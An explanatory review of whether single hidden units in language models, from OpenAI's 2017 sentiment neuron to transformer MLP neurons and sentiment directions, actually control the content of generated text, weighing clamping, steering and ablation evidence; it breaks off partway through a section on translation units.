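# Whether individual hidden units in language models control the content of generated text

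## What a hidden unit is and what it would mean for it to control text

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. To do this, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers. A hidden unit is the slot that holds one of these numbers. Most of the numbers look meaningless to a human reader, but a few vary with something recognisable. One might be high in favourable reviews and low in hostile ones, for instance. Researchers at OpenAI described the best-known example, the "sentiment neuron", in 2017. Since then, many groups have overwritten such numbers while a model was generating text, to see how this affected the text.

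Overwriting the unit often changes the text, but it is harder to say what kind of change it makes. It may reverse the verdict on the film, or it may only make "great" and "wonderful" more likely wherever the text calls for an adjective. Changing some units has no effect on the text, even though they track a property very well.

### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

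p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later one. A 300-word review takes several hundred of these steps.

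### Recurrent units and transformer neurons

A recurrent network, the older design, maintains a single list of numbers, called the hidden state, as it processes text. At each step it computes a new state from the previous one and the newest token: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). Each position in the list is a unit, and the number it holds at a given step is its activation. Because each state is computed from the one before, a unit can keep a value over a long passage, and a value set by an experimenter will affect everything computed afterward.

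Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, have no such running list. Each position in the text has its own vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard account of this vector as a "residual stream". The vector starts as a numerical code for the token at that position. Every layer then adds to it twice. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, and an MLP block (also called a feed-forward block) adds the result of a computation on that position alone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get the logits.

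Inside each MLP block sits a wide hidden layer, and a neuron is one unit of that layer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of the block as a plain sum over its neurons:

o = Σ_i a_i v_i

The activation a_i changes from token to token, but the neuron's write direction v_i is fixed once training ends, so the neuron can only add more or less of the same vector to the residual stream. Most current models use gated neurons, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes in detail. A gated neuron's activation combines the dot products of two separate weight vectors with the residual stream. It can be positive or negative, so zero is not its minimum, and the neuron can push the stream along its write direction or against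 it.

Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single output dimension of any component, in both recurrent networks and transformers. In most recent intervention experiments, it refers only to MLP neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons in models of roughly two to four billion parameters, so a claim about one neuron concerns a very small part of the model. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a neuron need not correspond to a human concept, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and represent several concepts in one neuron (superposition).

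### Changing an activation

An intervention changes an activation while the model runs and leaves the weights and the prompt alone. Writing a for the unit's activation at some position, the usual choices are:

- clamping: a ← c
- additive steering: a ← a + Δ
- ablation: a ← 0, or a ← the unit's average, or a ← its value on another text

Clamping fixes a unit at a constant, which can lie inside or outside the unit's normal range. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses constants inside that range, the 1st or 99th percentile of each unit's values over a dataset. Clamping at any constant also removes whatever information the unit carried about the text, because its value no longer varies with the text.

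Additive steering adds a constant Δ to a unit's activation, which still varies from token to token. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, do this to a single neuron at every position in the prompt and the generated text. Given the sum above, adding Δ to a neuron's activation is the same as adding the vector Δ·v to the residual stream. The strength of this intervention, or its dose, depends on the length of Δ·v relative to the length of the residual stream vector, so comparing Δ alone across neurons or models means little.

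In work on models that produce speech, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares adding a constant to a unit's activation *a*, multiplying *a* by (1 + α), and setting a floor, max(*a*, α). Multiplication leaves an activation of zero unchanged, so it amplifies only what is already there, while an offset or a floor can activate a unit in a text that would not otherwise activate it.

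What an ablation tests depends heavily on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and the activation may never be near it in normal use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing the activation with its mean, or with its value on a different text, deletes only the information that varies from text to text and preserves whatever is constant.

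Any of these interventions might change the output just by disturbing the network. The standard check is a matched random control, which applies the same intervention at the same strength to randomly chosen units. Li and Subramani choose their random units from outside the set under study and match that set in number and type of component. If the random units change the output as much as the selected ones, the selection method has not identified units with a special effect on it.

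Passing this control doesn't show that neurons carry information about the answer, though. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons that mattered when Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons in the same layers had no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with the values they take on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The activations were almost the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model relied on this near-constant signal, and nothing in the results suggests that the neurons carried information about particular capitals.

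The position of the intervention also matters. Yavuz intervenes only at the last token of the prompt. *Psychological Concept Neurons* intervenes only at the first generated token, in a task where the whole answer is one token naming a psychological domain. An experiment with one-token answers can show that a set of units affects a choice, but it cannot separate control of a word from control of content, because the answer contains only one word.

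### Detector, surface statistic or control knob

Suppose a unit's activation is high in favourable film reviews and low in hostile ones. At least three arrangements inside the network would produce this pattern.

The unit may be a detector. In that case, its activation predicts the text's sentiment, but changing the activation does not change the sentiment, because another part of the network determines it.

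A hidden unit may be tied to a surface statistic, a word-level regularity that accompanies the property. Favourable reviews contain "great", "loved" and "perfect" more often than hostile ones do, so a unit that raises the odds of those words will correlate with sentiment, and increasing its activation will change the text. But the unit acts on the words rather than the sentiment, and the same words can appear in criticism, as in "a great disappointment".

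The unit may instead control the review's verdict. Raising its value would then make the verdict favourable, along with the reasons for it and the final recommendation, and lowering it would make them all unfavourable. The plot summary and grammar would not change.

Correlation alone is not enough to distinguish among these. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about model internals by the evidence they need. Observing that an activation occurs with a property supports a claim of association. Changing the activation and seeing the output change supports a claim about the effect of that change on the prompts tested. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt, had the activation been different, needs still stronger assumptions. A common mistake is to conclude that a model uses an activation to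 compute a property because the property can be read off that activation. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half can be read as claiming more than the method supports. They attribute this to loose terminology, which does not mean that the findings were wrong.

If changing a unit's activation changes the text, the unit is not a pure detector. But this is no evidence that it is a control knob rather than a surface statistic, because the text would change in either case.

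### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Three criteria define control more exactly. A unit is sufficient for a property if setting it produces the property in text that would otherwise lack it. It is necessary if removing it eliminates the property from text that would otherwise have it. It is specific if setting or removing it changes little else.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to show that a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If component C turns on when either A or B is on, restoring A is enough to turn C back on after both have been disabled. But A isn't necessary, because disabling it alone leaves B to keep C on. If C instead needs both A and B, disabling A turns C off, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone isn't enough to turn C back on. Both arrangements occur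 in real transformers. Some have backup components that compensate when others are disabled, and in one measurement cited in the paper, these replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. An experiment that only disables components would therefore badly underestimate the original component's contribution.

Yavuz found the "or" arrangement among neurons, using two-step questions such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on only the first step into a run on the full question often made the model answer "France". Among the questions where the 12 neurons together switched the model's preference, each of two non-overlapping subsets could also switch it on its own in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for a second and 7 of 8 for a third. Neither subset was necessary in those cases.

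Whether units count as sufficient also depends heavily on the values they are fixed at and the output they must preserve. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, call a set of units sufficient if fixing their activations keeps the model's next token the same in at least 90% of edited versions of the prompt. Their units belong to a more interpretable replacement model that approximates the original network, so they are not strictly MLP neurons. On a sentiment-classification dataset, fixing an average of 1.53 units kept the token in about 92% of cases, whereas fixing the ten units with the largest measured contributions kept it in 31%. This large difference supports their point that a large contribution guarantees neither necessity nor sufficiency. But the method fixes each unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, and it preserves only a single token. Yu and colleagues warn that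 too large a multiplier turns the exercise into a study of one neuron's preferred output.

Specificity, meaning a lack of side effects, is independent of both necessity and sufficiency. Clamping a unit so that every review becomes "great great great" is sufficient to produce positive words, but it ruins the rest of the text. A unit whose removal destroys the grammar is necessary for favourable reviews, but only because it is necessary for any review. A unit connected to nothing has no side effects, so a lack of side effects matters only if the unit also has a main effect.

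Li and Subramani tested whether the components necessary for a task are also specific to it. For six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, they located the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most in each of five models. Zeroing these components usually hurt performance on the task more than zeroing a matched random set. But zeroing the components found for a different task hurt almost as much, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of locating components and 5.4 under another. The components were generally important rather than specific to one task. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific, since removing a task's own neurons hurt performance far more than removing another task's. However, these sets varied widely between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in the sets for at least half of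 a task's examples made up only about 4% of the set for any one example.

A lack of specificity can appear in generated text as leakage into neighbouring categories. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model rewrites sentences with masculine wording while the experimenters switch off the neurons found for feminine and neutral wording. This should reduce neutral wording, but with one earlier method of choosing the neurons, neutral wording rose by 2.23 percentage points.

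### How a push on one word becomes a push on the text

The arithmetic of a word-level push is short. If nothing intervenes between the neuron and the output, a shift of Δ changes the logit of a word w by Δ times the dot product of v with the output vector of w. Say the dot product for "great" is 0.5 and Δ is 4, so that the logit rises by 2, and say that no other logit changes. If "great" had a probability of 0.10 before, then afterwards it has

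0.10 × e² / (0.90 + 0.10 × e²) = 0.739 / 1.639 ≈ 0.45

The probabilities of all the other words shrink in proportion. The same push on a word with a probability of 0.0001 raises it only to about 0.0007. A moderate push therefore affects the text mainly where the word already fitted, such as after "The film was". The result reads like natural prose, which can make the intervention seem more sophisticated than it is.

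The model computes each token from the text so far, so changing one token can change what follows. Suppose an unmodified model goes on to write a favourable review 90% of the time after "The film was great" and 50% of the time after any other word in that slot. If the push raises the probability of "great" from 10% to 45%, the share of favourable reviews rises from 54% (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.5) to 68% (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.5). The experimenter intervened on only that token, and the unmodified model produced the reasons, the praise for the actors and the closing recommendation by continuing a favourable opening, as it would have done if a person had typed the word.

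Most experiments intervene at every step of generation, so the effect accumulates. If "great" has a 1% chance at each of 50 positions, the text contains it at least once about 39% of the time. Adding 2 to its logit at every position raises the chance per position to about 7%, and the word then appears in 97% of texts. Both text-level figures treat the positions as independent, which is a crude assumption.

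Geva and colleagues inspected which words the write directions of GPT-2's neurons promote, then increased the weight of only ten neurons. The toxicity of the generated text fell by almost half. Toxicity is a property of whole passages, but the intervention worked by promoting particular words. The drop is therefore consistent with a simple explanation in which milder words appear early and the rest of the passage continues in the same tone.

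A unit that only makes the word "great" more likely may be enough for somebody who just wants favourable reviews. Joshi and colleagues would call it a control handle, which is useful but is not yet evidence that the unit governs sentiment in the model's own computation. A unit that does govern sentiment should still work in a language that does not use the word "great", or when the prompt has already fixed a damning verdict, whereas a unit that only promotes "great" would have little effect.

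Neurons may do more than promote particular words. The calculation above covers only the direct path from the neuron to the logits. A neuron in a middle layer also changes the input to every later layer, at its own position and, through attention, at later ones, and those layers can respond in ways that the list of promoted words would not predict. If a single neuron does control content, it is more likely to do so through these later layers than through the direct path. Telling the two routes apart requires keeping changes in the generated words from feeding back into the model, for instance by holding those words fixed and looking at what the intervention still changes.

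### What counts as content

High-level content means a property of a passage that many different wordings could express and that no single token determines. The table lists the properties that experimenters have tried to change or should monitor. For each property, it gives the kind of change that would count as a change in it and a word-level change that only resembles one.

| Property | A change in content | A word-level imitation |
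|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | A review turns from condemnation to praise, reasons included | "Great" appears, as in "a great disappointment" |
| Topic | A match report becomes an article about cooking | Food words turn up in a match report |
| Language | The reply to an English prompt comes in fluent Chinese | Stray Chinese words in an English sentence |
| Factual claims | A landmark moves to another country, and the directions for getting there change too | The new country's name appears beside the old directions |
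| Stance | Advice moves from sell to buy, and the evidence cited moves with it | "Buy" fills a one-word answer slot |
| Persona | A character's outlook holds across unrelated questions | Catchphrases |
| Coherence | An argument holds together or falls apart | One favoured word recurs too often |

Of these rows, language is probably the easiest to fake, because a few Chinese tokens make further Chinese tokens much more likely, so a brief intervention could change the language of a whole reply. Stance is harder to fake when the experiment measures more than the verdict. Park and colleagues, for example, examine whether the intervention changes which evidence is stressed in the written rationale for an investment decision.

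Coherence is on the list because a large enough change to a neuron's activation will make the text incoherent, even though researchers aren't looking for that effect. An automatic sentiment classifier will still give the incoherent text a score.

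## The sentiment neuron of 2017

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, tested whether a network trained only to predict text would learn features useful for other tasks, especially telling positive reviews from negative ones. They did not set out to find a unit that controls text. Earlier networks of this kind had been trained on novels and did poorly on reviews of consumer goods. Radford and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was part of the reason, so they trained their network on 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014 (about 38 billion bytes), which closely resembled the text in their tests.

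### The model

The model processes text one byte at a time, which in English means one character at a time. At each step it predicts the next byte, so it chooses among at most 256 options instead of tens of thousands of tokens. It is a recurrent network, a multiplicative LSTM (long short-term memory), with a single layer of 4,096 units. Each unit in an LSTM holds two numbers, a cell state c that serves as memory and a hidden state h that the rest of the network uses:

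c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · u_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at every byte. The number u_t is the new content that could enter the cell state. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the unit keeps its cell state almost unchanged, so it can hold a property of the review while the network spells out individual words. The multiplicative version multiplies a transformed copy of the previous hidden state by a transformed copy of the current byte and feeds the product into the gates and u_t, so each byte can change the state differently.

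Training took one pass through the reviews and about a month on four graphics processors. The finished model reached 1.12 bits per byte, meaning it assigned the correct next byte a geometric mean probability of about 0.46.

### How one unit stood out

To test the model's features, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and recorded all 4,096 cell states after the last byte, squashed into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on those numbers. With labels y of +1 or −1, the classifier's weights w and offset b minimise

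Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (w · x_i + b))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The last term is an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself.

The classifier that used all the units reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews. The previous best result was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. The classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that ensemble, which had learned from 6,920.

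Radford and colleagues tested the single unit on IMDB, a dataset of full-length film reviews. They fitted one threshold to the unit's final value and classified reviews with values above it as favourable. The table compares the results with those of other methods of the time.

| Method on IMDB | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier on word sequences of up to three words (NB-SVM) | 91.87% |
| The sentiment unit with a threshold | 92.30% |
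| LSTM pretrained on unlabelled text, then trained on labels (SA-LSTM) | 92.76% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| TopicRNN | 93.76% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 94.09% |

All the other units together added only 0.58 percentage points. Radford and colleagues concluded that the one unit holds almost all of the model's sentiment information.

According to OpenAI, the unit's value shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous" as the model processes a review, but it also changes by a large amount when a sentence or phrase ends. In a sentence complaining that most of something "got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence. A simple count of good and bad words would not change at that point, because "in the film" expresses no opinion.

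The features worked less well on text that was less like product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using all the units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier based on counts of word sequences. The model also did poorly at judging how closely two descriptions of images or videos were related in meaning.

### Fixing the unit during generation

To test whether the unit affected generated text or only detected sentiment, Radford and colleagues fixed its hidden state at 1 or −1 for every step of generation and sampled new reviews. They printed five random samples for each setting and reported that the reviews matched the setting. OpenAI went further in its post, calling the unit "a direct dial to control the sentiment".

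The two settings are extreme, because a hidden state always lies strictly between −1 and 1 and the clamp held the unit at the edge of that range. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, a repackaged copy of the released network, includes code that colours text by this unit's hidden state on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1, so ordinary reviews probably produce values about a tenth the size of the clamped ones. Radford and colleagues reported no intermediate settings, so it is unclear whether sentiment changes gradually with the unit's value.

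Because this model predicts bytes, the clamp cannot have worked by directly promoting favourable words. The model computes its scores for the next byte as

z_t = W h_t + b

When an experimenter fixes one unit's value, that unit adds the same numbers to the next-byte scores at every step. This can make the letter "g" more likely everywhere, but it cannot favour "great" over "gross". Any effect on sentiment has to come through the recurrence, where the fixed value changes how the other 4,095 units respond to each new byte. Those units may turn the value into a preference for certain words, for instance by completing "gr" as "great" more often. The surface-statistic explanation therefore remains possible, but it has to involve the rest of the network.

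### What the ten samples show

The five samples with the unit at 1 are all favourable. They concern fitted trousers, a replacement cord, a hammock, a newsletter and some kind of weapon for role-players. The five samples with the unit at −1 all contain complaints. They concern a blank package, something that attaches to a crib, an item that doesn't fit, a broken product and a cover or support for the back.

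Some of this is hard to attribute to adjectives alone. The imaginary reviewer of the cord offers no emphatic praise, but says that it works and that they keep three in the kitchen in case one needs replacing. The reviewer of the package complains that it arrived blank and without a barcode, which explains the disappointment as well as expressing it. These details are part of a review's content in the relevant sense, though two examples can't establish how often they occur.

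Three of the five negative samples open with praise. One begins "Great little item", another calls its product "great", and a third praises the cover and its fit before complaining about an "annoying rear piece". The clamp was in place from the start, so it evidently does not determine the tone of every phrase. The later change of tone suggests that the clamp pulls the review as a whole toward a complaint, but it would also occur if the clamp made a complaint slightly more likely in each sentence.

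A revised version of the paper, submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), acknowledges the mixed samples. It describes the manipulation's effect as "noticeable", where the 2017 text had "strong". It suggests that the model may lean toward praise whatever the unit's value because the training data contain more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

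Because of this imbalance, nearly all the evidence that the unit affects generation comes from the five negative samples. Suppose that the model, without intervention, generates five favourable reviews for every hostile one. Five favourable samples in a row would then occur by chance about 40% of the time, since (5/6)^5 ≈ 0.40, while five hostile ones would occur about once in 7,776 trials. The assumption is crude, because it ignores middling ratings and counts mixed reviews as hostile, but the favourable samples are still much weaker evidence.

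The samples show no sign that topic or fluency changed along with sentiment. Both the products and the quality of the prose vary within each set. The positive review of the weapon ends by recommending something for chess lovers to watch, while the negative review of the ill-fitting item mentions "straight high sticks" and then compares the item to other "buds". But the samples don't share an opening or a random seed, and the paper includes none from the unclamped model. Ten unmatched samples could reveal only gross damage, such as endless repetition, and not a smaller change, such as a shift from clothing toward electronics.

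Radford and colleagues reported no success rate over a larger set of samples and no scores for topic or coherence. They ran no matched random control and did not ablate the unit during generation to test whether it is necessary.

### An independent attempt with difficult openings

A month after the paper, Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, repeated the clamping on the released model. He also fixed the unit to positive and had the model continue from "I can't", which often begins a complaint. One continuation began "I can't wait to try the other flavors" and went on to call them delicious. This result is more informative than another review containing "great", because the model produced a favourable statement by changing what the opening words meant. Another continuation was "I can't believe I bought this book." Chada counted it among the successes, but most readers would probably take it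 as regret.

He also reported outputs that did not match the setting, such as a sentence praising a DVD's picture and sound. Like Radford and colleagues, he gave no success rate.

Chada then fixed a different unit, number 801, at −1 and obtained a rave review of a film. He saw this as a hint that unit 801 is also connected to sentiment, but the hint is very weak because a model trained mostly on five-star reviews would often produce a rave without any intervention. The result also cannot serve as a random control, because Chada picked the unit for its relatively large weight in a sentiment classifier.

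### Is the sentiment information only in this unit?

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest tested more closely the claim that one unit holds almost all the sentiment information. They used the weights OpenAI had released to train classifiers on all 4,096 units, on all the units except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. In the table, MR is a set of sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, and CR is a set of customer reviews.

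| Dataset | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| MR | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| CR | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points. On SST, removing it raised accuracy by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of this size. Donnelly and Roegiest infer from this rise that the unit can hinder classification, but so small a difference is not evidence of that.

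As the last column shows, the unit does best on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim. On the three sets of short texts, the unit alone is about three percentage points less accurate than the full set of units. On SST, the error rate rises from 8.24% to 11.48%, which is 39% more mistakes.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random samples of 100 units each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on SST. The comparison is uneven, because each classifier could combine 100 numbers while the sentiment unit supplied only one. But the result refutes the claim that nearly all the sentiment information is in one unit. Much of it is spread across the network, and a random 2.4% of the units is usually enough to recover it.

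None of this shows whether the unit controls generation. Dropping a unit from a classifier tests whether it adds any information about the label beyond the other 4,095. Suppose the model relied only on unit A when choosing between praise and complaint, and unit B always copied A without affecting the output. A classifier could lose A and do just as well with B. Clamping A would still reverse the sentiment of the generated reviews, while clamping B would have no effect. A classifier can therefore remain accurate without a unit even if that unit completely controls the sentiment of generated text.

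Donnelly and Roegiest did not remove the unit from the language model. It was still active while the model processed each review, and it influenced the other units through the recurrence at every byte, so some of the information the classifier found in those units may have come from the sentiment unit. Testing whether the unit is necessary would require ablating it while the model is running.

### Sensitivity to the last words

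Another experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to generation. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example and classified the text again. "Wonderful" lowered the classifier's accuracy on SST from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance, and "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30% with "Wonderful" and 53.17% with "Terrible".

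These classifiers used the final state of all the units. When Donnelly and Roegiest instead averaged each unit's value over the whole text, accuracy on SST stayed near 89% with either word added, though this was lower than the final state's accuracy on unaltered text. The network's state thus reflects the most recent words much more than the review as a whole. Radford and colleagues had already described the sentiment unit as an estimate of local sentiment, and suspected that the model concentrates on the last few sentences of a document.

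If the sentiment unit shares this bias, clamping it at −1 might keep the network in the state that normally follows a harsh remark. Each new sentence would then tend to be harsh, because harsh sentences cluster in reviews, and the result would look much like a review with a settled negative verdict. One could distinguish these cases by clamping the unit during the first sentence only, replacing that sentence's words with neutral ones, and letting the unit vary freely afterwards. The effect should persist through the rest of the review if the network has stored a verdict, and fade if its state reflects only the latest remarks.

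The unit classifies whole documents more accurately than this suggests. Chada classified Yelp reviews using only the sign of the unit's final value and was right 93.67% of the time. He found no relation between a review's length and its chance of error. In his examples, the unit also stayed positive through isolated negative words such as "expensive". It failed on sarcasm and on a review that criticised one restaurant and then praised another, where its final value reflected the praise.

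### Models that other people trained

Sentiment units also appeared in other models, which makes it less likely that the first one arose by luck. The 2018 version of the paper describes a second model, trained with the same settings except for a change in how the weights are expressed. Its best unit reached 92.42% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 92.30% for the original unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a strongly predictive unit in a model they trained themselves.

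In their model the unit had the opposite polarity, with high values for hostile reviews, as it did in a reproduction by the chip maker NVIDIA. This is to be expected, because training does not favor either sign. The tanh function is symmetric, so reversing the sign of one unit's content and of all its outgoing weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged. NVIDIA's code, *sentiment discovery*, also made such checks much faster by cutting the training time from a month to five days on eight newer processors.

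The amount of training text matters. Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, trained smaller versions of the model on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit developed with 0.2 million reviews. Her best classifier using all the units reached about 87% on SST, compared with the original's 92%.

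Denk also looked for other kinds of units. In models trained on 23,220 emails, the unit most useful for recognising spam gave very uneven results, although in a preliminary run with different code it reached 87%, compared with 91% for all the units. In models trained on song lyrics, she found no unit that tracked whether a song was happy or sad. The full set of units also did poorly, so it is impossible to tell whether mood is harder to isolate in one unit or whether 57,650 lyrics were too few to learn it from.

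These reproductions make it very likely that a recurrent network trained on enough reviews will develop one unit that largely represents sentiment. But they are only evidence that the unit detects sentiment. The only published evidence on whether clamping the unit controls the sentiment of generated text is still the ten original samples and the handful from Chada.

### Sentiment in transformers

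Radford and colleagues guessed at two reasons why a single unit represented sentiment. Sentiment is very useful for predicting the next character of a review, and an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may make the network more likely to represent a property in one unit. A transformer's residual stream has no such gates. Rotating all its coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason for sentiment to align with any single coordinate.

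Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment was not confined to a single unit in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. They looked for a direction in the residual stream, meaning a weighted combination of its coordinates, that separates positive from negative words. They used a small set of short film verdicts, made from a template and a few dozen adjectives such as "fantastic" and "dreadful". Five methods of fitting the direction gave similar answers in the smallest GPT-2. The simplest subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. None of the directions was sparse, so each drew on many coordinates.

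The direction responds to meaning in context as well as to individual words. In 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the value at the negated word changed from negative in the first layer to positive by the tenth in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the fitting method.

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues changed a vector only along it. With d as a direction of length 1, they replaced the vector o from one text by

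o′ = o − (o · d) d + (o_new · d) d

where o_new comes from a text with the opposite sentiment. Everything at right angles to d stays the same. This is the equivalent of overwriting one unit with its value on another text, except that the "unit" is now a combination of coordinates.

They applied the method to 460 pairs of SST phrases that one Pythia model could already classify, and measured how often the model switched between the answers "Positive" and "Negative". The most effective direction, which an optimiser had tuned on the template sentences for this kind of replacement, switched 53.5% of the answers. Directions from the four simpler methods switched between 12.3% and 17.4%, and a random direction switched 0.6%. The controls make this evidence much stronger than the evidence for the sentiment neuron, but the experiment measured a one-word label rather than a passage of text. The large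 gap between methods also shows that a causal result can depend heavily on choosing the direction for its causal effect.

Deleting the sentiment direction at every token and layer of a larger Pythia model also lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% on phrases that the model had previously classified correctly. Deleting random directions changed the results by less than one percent. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points. The model evidently stores a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it, where attention heads can retrieve it later. This resembles the recurrent unit's large updates at the ends of sentences, although a transformer has to store the information at many positions instead of carrying one running value.

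Tigges and colleagues tested freely generated text with only one opening, in which the writer enjoyed and even loved a film. They added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction to an early layer of GPT-2, and the continuations gradually became more hostile while remaining fairly coherent. This is impressive given such a favourable opening, but the intervention may have changed how the model processed the word "loved" rather than making it write negatively about a film it still represented as well liked. Tigges and colleagues warn that adding a vector can push activations outside their normal range, though they find the smoothness of the change somewhat reassuring.

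They also doubt that they found the only sentiment direction, and suspect that it would split into more specific ones. A later paper, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), examines this possibility by comparing positive and negative accounts of the same event across different uses of sentiment. It argues that one shared direction may miss part of the representation, partly because the direction researchers recover can vary with their data and fitting method.

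Other work attributes control of sentiment to interactions between components. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied how models reverse the sentiment of a text while changing as little else as possible. They found that the original sentiment is preserved mainly by specific attention heads. The reversal depends on a circuit of attention and MLP layers that combines the requested sentiment with the emotional words already in the text.

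Individual neurons still contribute to this representation of sentiment. Tigges and colleagues found that a few MLP neurons in the smallest GPT-2 have write directions unusually close to the sentiment direction. One activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another activates on negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", and a third on "but" after "not bad". Each seems to handle a narrow grammatical case in which the sentiment of a phrase differs from that of its words. Overwriting one of these neurons would probably change how the model handles that construction rather than the opinion of a whole review, but Tigges and colleagues did not test this.

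## Small groups of units that set tense, language or topic

A neuron that handles one negated construction cannot set the tone of a whole review, but a group of units might. Researchers have tested groups of one to several thousand units on properties ranging from verb tense to the topic of a story. The experiments from before 2025, which used recurrent translation systems and early language models, are now dated, but they still offer some of the clearest measurements of how control grows with the number of units.

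### Tense, number and gender in translation

Translation is a convenient test because a change in one grammatical property of the output is easy to check. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 recurrent networks on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English. In each network, an encoder turned every English word into 500 numbers, one per unit, and a decoder generated the output from them.

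They first ranked the units without any grammatical labels. They assumed that independently trained networks learn the same important properties, so that a unit probably matters if a unit in another network behaves like it. The simplest of their scores for unit i of network m is

MaxCorr(i, m) = max |ρ(x_i^m, x_j^m′)|

Here x is a unit's activation across the words of the corpus, ρ is the correlation between two units, and the maximum runs over every unit j of every other network m′. Zeroing the 50 top-ranked units of an English–Spanish network lowered its BLEU score (overlap with reference translations, from 0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. The ranking therefore identifies units that are important for translation quality. But many of the top units tracked a word's position in the sentence, which matters for translation but has little to do with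 content.

In their experiments on controlling translations, Bau and colleagues used labels to find the units whose activation on an English word best predicted the tense, number or gender of the matching word in the translation. They overwrote those units at that word only and let the decoder continue. They set each unit to a value on the line through its average activations for the two tenses (or numbers, or genders), and tuned how far along that line to go.

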